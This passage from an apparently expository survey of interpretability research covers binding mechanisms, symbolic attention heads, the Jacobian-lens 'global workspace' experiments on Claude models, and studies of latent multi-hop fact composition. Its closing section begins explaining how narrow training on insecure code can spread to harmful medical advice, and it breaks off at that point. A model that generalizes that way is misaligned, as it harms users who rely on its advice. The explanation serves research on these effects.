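The three mechanisms point to positions i_P, i_L and i_R, and each w is a weight. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, with width σ. The brackets equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive weights vary with position, as does σ, which is greater in the middle of the list. For a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions based on position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every group as equally likely.

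The formula describes both successes and failures. A model can use the same binding mechanisms for names and foods it has never seen paired, yet give the wrong food because its positional information is imprecise in the middle of a long list. When the researchers added up to 10,000 tokens of filler text, the positional information for the first half of the list almost disappeared, except for the first group.

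### Rules that apply to any word

In another kind of prompt, only the pattern of the words matters. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B two complete examples of a pattern and an unfinished third. An invented example is "dog cup dog, pen sky pen, tree lamp", where the next word should be "tree". The pattern was either ABA, as here, or ABB. With randomly chosen words, the model completed 95% of the patterns correctly.

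The researchers identified three sets of attention heads that work in sequence:

1. In early layers, heads at the third word of each example attend to the earlier word that matches it. They pass on mainly where that word stood in the example, which turns "dog" into something like the variable A.
2. In middle layers, heads at the end of the prompt attend to the third words of the finished examples and predict that the next variable is also A.
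3. In later layers, heads find the word that plays the part of A in the unfinished example and copy it. Here that word is "tree".

Yang and colleagues compared prompts such as "dog cup dog" and "cup dog dog" to separate variables from words. The third word is the same, but it stands for A in the first prompt and B in the second. Copying the output of the early or middle heads from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the answer for the other pattern. When the researchers removed the most important heads in any of the three sets, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. They had to remove almost all of the less important heads in the same layers to get that effect.

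The middle heads are largely the same ones that Yin and Steinhardt studied, which compute a code for the task, and they are mostly different from ordinary induction heads. The whole sequence also resembles how the small network replaced colours with positions and then attached new colours to those positions. Researchers had trained that network specifically for such problems, whereas Llama3-70B developed its heads through general training.

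The variables are not perfectly abstract. The outputs of the early and middle heads still contain some information about the particular words, although the rule does not depend on which words are used. Yang and colleagues suggest this might help explain content effects, in which a model reasons more accurately about some subjects than others when the logical form is the same. They did not test the idea, and their task used randomly chosen words.

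## Concepts held in a shared format and used by many operations

When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for Texas with those for California, the model named California's capital. This tested one operation, finding a state's capital. If a model stores concepts in a shared format that many operations use, a single edit should also change its answers to other questions about the same place. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated some tests on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of how the brain makes some information available to many processes at once.

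### The Jacobian lens

The researchers first needed a way to describe a layer's activity in words. After its last layer, a language model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to the residual stream at an earlier layer. This works fairly well in late layers, but earlier layers represent the same concepts along different directions, so the resulting words often make no sense. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, converts the earlier layer's vector into the form the last layer uses before applying W_U.

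To find the conversion, Gurnee and colleagues calculate what would happen if the residual stream changed very slightly at layer ℓ and position t. The change would pass through the remaining layers and alter the final residual stream at that position and at later ones. A matrix called the Jacobian lists how fast each entry of the final vector changes with each entry of the earlier one. The lens uses an average of these matrices:

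J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average covers every position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. To read a vector h at layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities are the readout.

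The average matters because a concept's effect depends on the context. Adding a little "spider" to the model's activity might mainly make it more likely to write "8" when answering a question about legs, or "web" in a story. Over many unrelated passages, these context-specific effects should largely cancel, leaving the general tendency to say "spider" at some point.

A readout can therefore show an intermediate step rather than a forecast of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens, which researchers train to match the model's final output. Through most of the network, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but it was the best at finding known intermediate steps. On one question, the model had to identify Mars and then give its colour. The tuned lens gave "red" from about a third of the way through the network,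 while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

### The J-space

The J-lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so one can write almost any activity as a mixture of J-lens vectors, and in many different ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time. The J-space consists of all the points of the form

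a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k

where each v is a J-lens vector, no a is negative, and k is usually at most 25. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest such point, and whatever is left over lies outside the J-space.

In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once. Together they accounted for no more than 10% of the variance in activity across inputs. The readouts made little sense in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they mostly gave the word the model was about to write. The experiments concentrate on the layers in between.

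Twenty-five active vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the readouts at any one point contained only about six of the words it had read so far, and only one or two in a single layer. When it read a list of 80 related words, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared in the readouts after the first few items, including words it had not yet reached. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the many animal vectors together represented the category.

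### Replacing a concept in the middle of a computation

To exchange one concept for another, the researchers measure how much of each J-lens vector an activation contains and swap the two amounts:

h(new) = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V holds the two vectors, c holds the two amounts, and σ swaps the amounts. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The rest of the activation stays the same.

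Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the J-lens readout in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, the answer changed to "6". A similar edit changed a planned rhyme. After a line ending in "night", the model was going to write "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" produced "the morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme.

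The researchers then tried 50 two-hop questions, which require chaining two facts through an unnamed middle item called the bridge entity. They swapped each bridge entity for another of the same kind and counted a success if the model's most likely output became the answer that matched the new entity. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These successes would be weaker evidence if the vector for "spider" already contained some of the vector for "8". Swapping the animals would then swap the answers directly, with no step from animal to legs. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by swapping either the bridge entity or the answer itself at different depths. The bridge entity swaps took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has worked out the number.

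Arithmetic gives a more detailed picture. On (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readouts from Opus 4.5 contained 21, then 42, then 49, each at a later depth. On the same sum, the researchers replaced intermediate results in Sonnet 4.5:

| Swap | Calculation that would follow | Answer that became most likely |
|---|---|---|
| 42 becomes 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 becomes 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| "doubled" becomes "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

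The same number, 63, led to different answers depending on which result it replaced. Later steps therefore used the new number as input, so the edits did more than push the model towards saying "63". Swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space.

### One edit and many questions

To test whether different operations use the same representation, Gurnee and colleagues made the same edit, swapping "France" for "China", in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, Anthropic argues that at most one answer would have changed if the model had stored France separately for each topic.

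The full test was less successful. It covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each category and 12 possible swaps per question, for a total of 192 trials. The expected answer came first in 76 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 trials, or 53%.

At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in 34 of 96 trials for months and animals combined, more often for months than for animals. It never worked for number words. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the right answer for the original item. The evidence for a shared format is therefore strong for countries and much weaker for the other categories.

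Swaps tended to fail when the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly active. For number words, the researchers suggest two explanations. The model might calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it might represent them along directions that do not match the vectors for the number words. The second explanation would mean that the lens is at fault, and would leave open whether numbers have a shared format.

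The network's weights provide separate evidence that many components use J-lens vectors. In the middle layers, an MLP amplified these vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but it amplified the directions that single neurons write to about as much as random ones. Some attention heads also specialise in copying J-lens vectors from one position to another. To test these heads, the researchers added the vector for a concept such as "lightning" while the model read a question about whether someone had planted a thought in it. The model named the concept in 54% of trials, but in only 9% after the researchers removed the top 1% of these heads. In ordinary text, the removal changed the most likely next token at only 5% of positions.

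How surprising this is depends on how the researchers chose the vectors. Anthropic published responses from outside experts as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long point out that a method that selects vectors by their effects on the output should find influential ones, even if each has its influence in a different way. They accept that the model has a set of representations available for report and reasoning, but are less sure that these belong to one system with shared mechanisms.

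### Flexible and automatic tasks

The model does not use the J-space for everything it does with a concept. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages in languages that the text never named, along with various tasks. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
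| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the readouts about equally often in every task. The swap changed nearly every answer that required naming the language or recalling something about it, but had little effect on the other two tasks. A concept can therefore be present in the J-space during a task that does not depend on it. But the researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question, so the Spanish words of the passage were still available to the attention heads, and those words may be enough for the model to continue writing in Spanish.

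In another experiment, the J-space contained line lengths only when the researchers asked about them. To continue a text with lines of even width, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. When Sonnet 4.5 continued such a text, no numbers appeared in the J-space readouts, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S, although the model never wrote the number.

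Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that do not depend on the J-space automatic, and contrast them with reporting a concept or using it flexibly. They cannot yet predict which group a new task will belong to, and some divisions are hard to guess. In one test, the model was given a sentence about a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and had to name either the country or a different country. The researchers removed the vector for "France" from the earlier J-space layers. The model could still name France when asked to, but over 63 such items it became about five times as likely to name the country described when asked for a different one. Avoiding a word therefore seems to require the concept in those earlier layers, even though saying the word does not.

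### Removing the J-space

Each swap changed one concept. To test the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the intact model's ten most likely output tokens at each position, so that the removal would not simply block the answer. The heaviest version covered the most layers.

Sonnet 4.5 normally answered almost all of the 50 two-hop questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero under the heaviest removal. On ordinary text, most next-token predictions changed much less. The researchers also ran a set of 14 tasks:

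| Little or no loss, even under the heaviest removal | Fell well below the intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Two-hop questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Trivia questions with free answers |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Summarising |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translating |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
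| | Decoding a simple cipher |
| | Writing sonnets |

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the split as one between shallow tasks and tasks that build on something the model has inferred. But the tasks on the left also mostly require the model to choose between options or copy from a text, whereas those on the right require it to produce an answer. Performance collapsed on trivia questions, which usually take one step of recall, but not on multiple-choice questions that also test knowledge. Removing J-lens vectors might therefore interfere with producing less predictable words as well as with reasoning.

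Results on school mathematics problems suggest that explanation is incomplete. The removal did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, even though writing out the steps means producing far more text. The researchers propose that the written steps serve some of the same function as the J-space. The removal can erase an intermediate result that exists only as internal activity, but not one that the model has already written down.

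### A small share of the variance

A swap of J-lens vectors can change an answer even if other parts of the activity would do so equally well. To compare them, Gurnee and colleagues represented each bridge entity in a second way, without using the lens. To get a vector for China, for example, they averaged the model's activity over prompts that hinted at China in different ways, and subtracted the average for all the bridge entities. They then split each of these vectors into a J-space part, with roughly 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. On 90 two-hop questions, they swapped each part separately:

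| What they swapped | Trials in which the answer changed as expected |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the averaged vector | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The small J-space part worked as well as the J-lens vectors and about twice as well as the much larger remainder. Most of the remainder's effect disappeared when the concept could not change in the J-space. This is probably because later layers normally use the remainder to write the new concept into the J-space, and the answer then depends on the concept written there.

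The researchers found an even larger difference when they asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the J-space part of a concept's vector brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest of the vector, with the change scaled to the same size, did so in 5%. The lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so this result is less surprising and less informative than the two-hop result, where the model never outputs the bridge entity.

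### What the lens misses

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it has no vector for a concept whose name takes several tokens. "Blackmail" appears in readouts only as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word, averaged the model's activity at the last position, and adjusted the averages to bring out what sets each word apart. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping the J-lens vectors for the first parts of the names did not. Longer names reduced the success of the J-lens but not of the template lens. However, the template lens sometimes gave the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

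A readout is also an unstructured list. One that contained "John", "loves" and "Mary" would look the same whether John loved Mary or Mary loved John, which is the problem Fodor and Pylyshyn raised about unstructured features. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may well organise the contents of its J-space in ways that the lens cannot detect. They also do not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space, and they cannot make sense of some readouts.

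Part of the noise may come from the averaging. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the J-lens, reports that the strongest effects are concentrated in a small share of the pairs of positions t and t′. Some of these pairs are close together, and others involve a few positions that have effects across much of the text. The paper treats the other pairs as noise and proposes building the lens from only the strongest ones.

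### Results on open models

Outside researchers cannot examine the Claude models directly, but they can apply the method to open ones. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, tried the J-lens on Google's Gemma 3 4B with a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" topped the readout in layers 22–24 of 34, while the logit lens gave "spider" only after layer 26. This confirms that the lens can find an unspoken concept in a small model. The test did not include a swap, so it does not show that the model used the concept.

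In his part of the expert commentary, Neel Nanda reports a fuller replication he attempted with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B. Tests in several languages worked, as did a test with misspelled words. Swaps had a weak effect on what the model said it was thinking of. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks could be because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is weaker. He finds the evidence for a shared store of intermediate results compelling, but doubts that all the details will hold for other models.

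A new finding from the replication illustrates how much the lens depends on a model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in readouts on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. When the researchers steered the model away from them, it recognised puns and wordplay less often. Claude might represent something similar that the J-lens cannot express as a single token. Nanda describes these results as preliminary.

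The two-hop questions gave the most awkward result, because swapping the bridge entity in Qwen changed answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda explains how this could happen without the model chaining facts. If the question asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might work out separately that the subject is something French and that the answer is a capital, then add the two directions to get "Paris". "France" and "Paris" would both contain the French direction, so swapping either one would change the answer. In Claude, the earlier effect of the bridge entity swaps counts against this explanation. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, with too many pairs as closely related as France and Paris.

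## Tests of whether models can combine two facts they know

A test of how often models combine facts has to rule out shortcuts like the one Nanda suspected in Qwen. It also has to distinguish between a model that knows both facts but fails to combine them and a model that is missing one of them.

### How the tests work

"In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" is a typical two-hop question, with Steven Spielberg as the bridge entity. Researchers first ask the model who directed *Jaws* and when Spielberg was born, and keep the two-hop question only if both answers are right. They then ask the model the two-hop question and require it to answer without a chain of thought.

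A right answer still does not establish that the model used Spielberg as the intermediate step. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" without knowing her birth year or where that year's Games were held, if it had often read her name near those words. The paper therefore excludes questions whose starting name and answer may have appeared together in training text. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) takes its facts from the public database Wikidata and excludes any chain in which the database has a direct link that skips a step.

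The compositionality gap measures how often a model fails to combine facts it knows. Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the term in work on GPT-3 models. It is the share

gap = (both facts right, two-hop answer wrong) / (both facts right)

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a public set of questions. The model knew both facts needed for 1,029 two-hop questions but answered 420 of them incorrectly, a gap of 41%. On three-hop questions, the gap was 477/807, or 59%. The gap excludes questions for which the model lacks a fact, so it can be small even when overall accuracy is poor.

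### Findings from 2024

Boshi Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on invented facts. Long after memorising their training questions, the networks began to answer new two-hop questions, an example of grokking. They still failed on questions whose facts had never been part of a two-hop question in training.

Eden Biran and colleagues found that pretrained language models sometimes failed because they identified the bridge entity only in their later layers, too late for the remaining layers to look up the second fact. Copying activity from a later layer back into an earlier one gave the model more layers to work with and corrected some of the wrong answers.

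In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Mikita Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, which ruled out shortcuts learned in pretraining. Without writing out steps, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation based on where a network stores its facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts, every one of which appeared on its own. Some of the facts also appeared as parts of two-hop training questions. The researchers then tested new two-hop questions of four types:

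| First fact in training | Second fact in training | Accuracy on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Alone and in two-hop questions | Alone and in two-hop questions | Perfect after long training |
| Only alone | Alone and in two-hop questions | Rises later in training |
| Alone and in two-hop questions | Only alone | Near chance |
| Only alone | Only alone | Near chance |

Chang and colleagues based their coverage principle on networks trained only on whole problems. Here the network was also trained on the separate facts, which helped with the first hop but not the second.

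Suppose the question is "Ana, mother, employer", Ana's mother is Clara, and Clara works at the bank. By layer 5, the vector at "mother" represents Clara. Late in training, the researchers could replace this vector with one for Clara taken from a different fact, and the network still answered correctly. The network had therefore learned to represent Clara similarly across facts, and accuracy on the first two rows of the table rose as these representations became more alike.

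The network has trouble with the next step, retrieving Clara's employer. When it learns "Clara, employer" as a separate fact, its lower layers retrieve "the bank" by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert the result into an output. In the two-hop question, Clara is not available until layer 5, so the upper layers have to retrieve her employer, which training on the separate fact never taught them to do. Zhang and colleagues checked this by using a linear formula to predict the final layer's vector from the one at layer 5. The formula was almost perfect for single facts and much less accurate for two-hop questions, where the upper layers have more to do.

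Two remedies helped. One was to give the upper layers extra training on the neglected facts, presented as internal vectors instead of words. This substantially improved accuracy on the questions the model had been getting wrong, although the extra training contained no two-hop questions. The other was a looped transformer, which passes its activity through the same four layers twice. A fact learned in those layers is then available on both passes, and this network generalised on all four types of question.

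Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, used a stricter test, in which the bridge entity appears in no two-hop training example. A standard transformer and a looped one both answered almost none of the questions correctly. Zhang and Chen designed looped networks, called Baton, that feed the bridge entity into the second pass in the same form as an input word. Two of the three versions were almost perfect when trained to predict only answers. When trained to predict every token, as language models are, Baton improved and then got worse. The decline occurred in the second hop, although the network could still recall both facts.

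### Exposure during pretraining

These networks learned strings of arbitrary symbols, but Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with ordinary sentences in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer, a closest friend, an enemy and other attributes. They trained a small GPT-2 model on biographies of all of them. For one group, the exposed people, the training data also included text that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of the exposed people, and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the people who had appeared only in biographies.

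Without the combined text, the model answered about 97% of single-fact questions about the biography-only group and about 1% of two-hop questions. Models with up to 774 million parameters did no better. The combined text had these effects:

| Combined text in pretraining | Two-hop accuracy, exposed people | Two-hop accuracy, biography-only people |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
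| Sentences that leave the friend unnamed | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds of sentence | 68% | 1% |
| Both kinds, plus the same facts as structured data | 76% | 1% |

No format helped with the biography-only people. Some formats made the model forget single facts about them, but in the last row it still answered 82% of single-fact questions about this group, so forgetting cannot explain the failure.

Even the 76% may not reflect much chaining. Sentences that don't name the friend state a combined fact directly, so the model could memorise "the birthday of Zinedine's friend" as if it were one of Zinedine's own attributes. Karmim and colleagues also suspect that the model learned associations specific to each person rather than a reusable way of combining facts. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1–2% throughout, which is consistent with this.

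### When the facts are in the prompt

If the problem lies in where a network stores its facts, putting the facts in the prompt should help. Detkov and colleagues tested this on large open models, including versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with written reasoning turned off. In one condition, the models had to combine real facts from memory, each of which they had recalled correctly on its own. In the other, the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 irrelevant chains of facts. These three models combined two facts from the prompt correctly 100% of the time, but two facts from memory only 37–64% of the time. With four or more facts from memory, they were right at most 12% of the time.

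Models can fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains them. Detkov and colleagues also gave the models a list of the links in a random network of 50–60 points. The same three models could name a direct neighbour of a given point at least 99% of the time, but they could name a point exactly two links away only 9–40% of the time. Finding a point two links away is harder than following a chain of named relations, because the model must also check that no shorter route exists.

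Smaller models can fail on much simpler prompts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens of web text. The two-hop test gives three people's birth years, then says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. A shortened version would be "Ann was born in 1987. Bob was born in the same year as Ann. Bob was born in the year of". Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy.

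Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better than guessing, which would score about 50%. Every other type of model scored within five points of that. Mixing 500 tokens of unrelated text into the prompt removed most of the larger transformers' advantage. With the same amount of unrelated text, transformers of every size still found a directly stated birth year at least 99.5% of the time, so they could retrieve single facts and had trouble only with the extra step.

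Allen-Zhu tested the models right after pretraining, whereas Detkov and colleagues tested finished models, some of them far larger. The results therefore suggest that two-hop reasoning over a prompt develops late, through scale, further training or both. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple examples of it early in pretraining.

### Answers found without the bridge entity

A model can also answer a two-hop question correctly with no sign of the bridge entity in its activity. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave models 18 tasks that each apply two functions in sequence, such as finding a word's opposite and then translating it into Spanish, or finding a film's director and then the director's birth year. They used the logit lens to look for the intermediate result in the residual stream of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

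On the Spanish task, the English opposite became prominent before the Spanish word did. On the film task, the logit lens showed no trace of the director, even when the model gave the correct birth year. In 82% of individual answers, the signal for an intermediate result was either very strong or very weak. The logit lens can miss concepts, but a different decoding method gave similar results, and interventions supported these results.

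Whether the model took a direct or a stepwise route was related to how it represents the words. For some tasks, adding one fixed vector to the vector for the input closely approximates the direction for the answer, much as word2vec could get from "king" to "queen". The better this approximation worked, the less the intermediate result appeared, and this relationship accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks in how strongly it appeared. The model's accuracy was only weakly related to which route it took.

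A low compositionality gap therefore doesn't show that a model chains facts. The gap also shrinks only slowly as models get larger. Over four representative tasks, it fell from 72% for Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters to 39% with 405 billion, and didn't improve beyond 70 billion.

### Which comes first, the bridge or the answer

When a model represents the bridge entity, that entity should appear in an earlier layer than the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this on questions the models answered correctly. They copied vectors from each layer into a second prompt that led the model to describe them in words, and recorded the first layer at which the model named each item in the chain.

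| Llama 3 8B | First bridge entity, read at the question's subject | Final answer, read at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions | Layer 4.6 | Layer 10.1 |
| Three-hop questions | Layer 4.1 | Layer 4.6 |
| Four-hop questions | Layer 5.6 | Layer 4.2 |

The bridge entity appeared well before the answer in two-hop questions, but in four-hop questions the answer appeared first on average. Liu and colleagues propose that words near the end of a question activate likely answers before the model has worked through the chain, and that attention in later layers selects the best-supported one. For instance, if a question ends by asking for a capital, early layers could activate some capitals.

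Liu and colleagues disrupted early-layer activity at different words to test whether the models rely on these early answers. Disrupting the last words of the question did more damage than disrupting the subject in GPT-J, an older and weaker model, but much less in Llama 3 8B, so early answers seem to matter more in weaker models. These results are compatible with the concept swaps in Claude, where the bridge entity took effect before the answer, because those questions had only two hops.

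### Frontier models without written steps

In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt tested commercial models in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. A typical question was "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The facts in each question are unrelated, so a model is unlikely to have read the answer somewhere. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

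GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions. Newer models did better, especially when Greenblatt added filler, which in this case meant the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question:

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

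The filler contains no information about the answer, so the gain presumably comes from the extra computation. On four-hop questions, all the models were at or near chance. The Gemini scores are slightly uncertain because Greenblatt could not switch off that model's reasoning, and instead marked any response containing reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt puts the probability that hidden reasoning substantially inflated the scores at a little under 10%.

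Another of Greenblatt's tests suggests that the difficulty is in doing lookups one after another. Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time when it had to recall two numbers and add them, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, its accuracy fell to 36%. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 7%.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do considerably more. In September 2026, Rohan Subramani compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...*, using 24 newly written questions. One series asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one after whom a city's airport is named. The versions differ in how they identify the city:

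| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As above, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol two or three. The test was small and informal, with 20 or 50 attempts per question, but the differences are large. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the safety research organisation Redwood Research, assembled a broader set of benchmarks that models must answer without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports that Astra also did better than GPT-5.5 on the suite's lookup task,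 which has chains of up to ten hops, scoring 100% compared with 63%. However, a lookup task may be easier than recalling facts from memory.

Astra is a looped transformer, and Subramani suspects that looping explains much of the improvement because each pass gives the model another chance to retrieve facts from its early layers. This hypothesis fits the explanation Zhang and colleagues gave for their small network. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence, not to looping.

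### What written steps repair

Greenblatt's test becomes much easier when a model can write out its steps. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 when it had to answer immediately, but with reasoning it answered 96.8% of all questions correctly, and more than 95% of those with four hops. It got 99.7% of the single steps right, so it knew almost all of the facts.

The experiments on small networks suggest why. Once the model has written that Tesla died at 86, the next run through the network starts from "86" in the first layer, so the model can find the element with a single-fact lookup in the layers where it learned to do so. Writing also puts recalled facts into the text, where Detkov and colleagues found that models combine facts much more reliably. Baton's success when trained only on answers supports this explanation, because those networks pass on the bridge entity in the form of an input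 word without writing anything. Extra computation from filler also helps, but it raised Gemini's two-hop score by only 14 points.

Reasoning can narrow the gap but does not always close it. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared models with and without reasoning, allowing up to 2,000 tokens for it. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, but the difference was smaller between DeepSeek-V3 (41%) and DeepSeek-R1 (31%). The prompts gave ten examples and no instructions, so some of the remaining errors may come from misunderstanding the task.

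### Why small networks fail where large models succeed

Karmim and colleagues' model scored 1% on two-hop questions about people whose biographies it had learned, while Astra can chain four or five facts. The models differ enormously in both size and training data. The small networks failed on facts that had only ever appeared alone in their training data. A large language model is trained on a great many texts that mention Belgrade, Einstein and the chemical elements, often indirectly or with several related facts in a row. Subramani's questions were new, but the facts in them had not appeared only in isolation.

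Balesni and colleagues compared new and familiar facts within the same models, so size cannot explain why those models failed with two invented facts but could succeed with one invented and one real fact. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the real fact should help most as the second hop, since pretraining could have taught the later layers to retrieve it. It is still unproven that ordinary text gives the later layers practice at retrieving facts, and Karmim and colleagues leave the question open.

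Familiarity with the facts cannot fully explain these results either. The large open models that Detkov and colleagues tested failed on 36–63% of two-hop questions about popular subjects, despite knowing every fact. When Greenblatt switched to better-known facts, Opus 4 improved from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. Astra did far better than Sol on the same questions, although the two models probably learned from similar text. A more direct test would be to teach a model like Astra pairs of invented facts, with each fact in a separate document, and ask it to combine them without writing out intermediate steps. Success would mean that the model can use a fact as a second hop without having been trained to use it that way, which the standard transformers in these experiments could not do.

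## Narrow training that changes behaviour in unrelated situations

In the two-hop experiments, training often had a limited effect: a model could learn a fact and still fail to use it as the second step of a question. Further training can also change far more than its designers intended. If many behaviours depend on one feature, strengthening that feature for one task alters the others too.

A made-up example shows how. Suppose a model's tendencies to write insecure code and to give harmful medical advice are

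code = 3s + p

medicine = 3s + q

Here s is the strength of a shared feature, perhaps one for recklessness, while p and q each affect only one task. Training on code alone raises the first tendency by 1. Because s has three times the effect of p, its gradient is three times as large, so s rises by 0.3 and p by 0.1. The tendency to give harmful medical advice then rises by 0.9. Nothing opposes this side effect, because the loss measures only the code.

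### Insecure code and harmful answers

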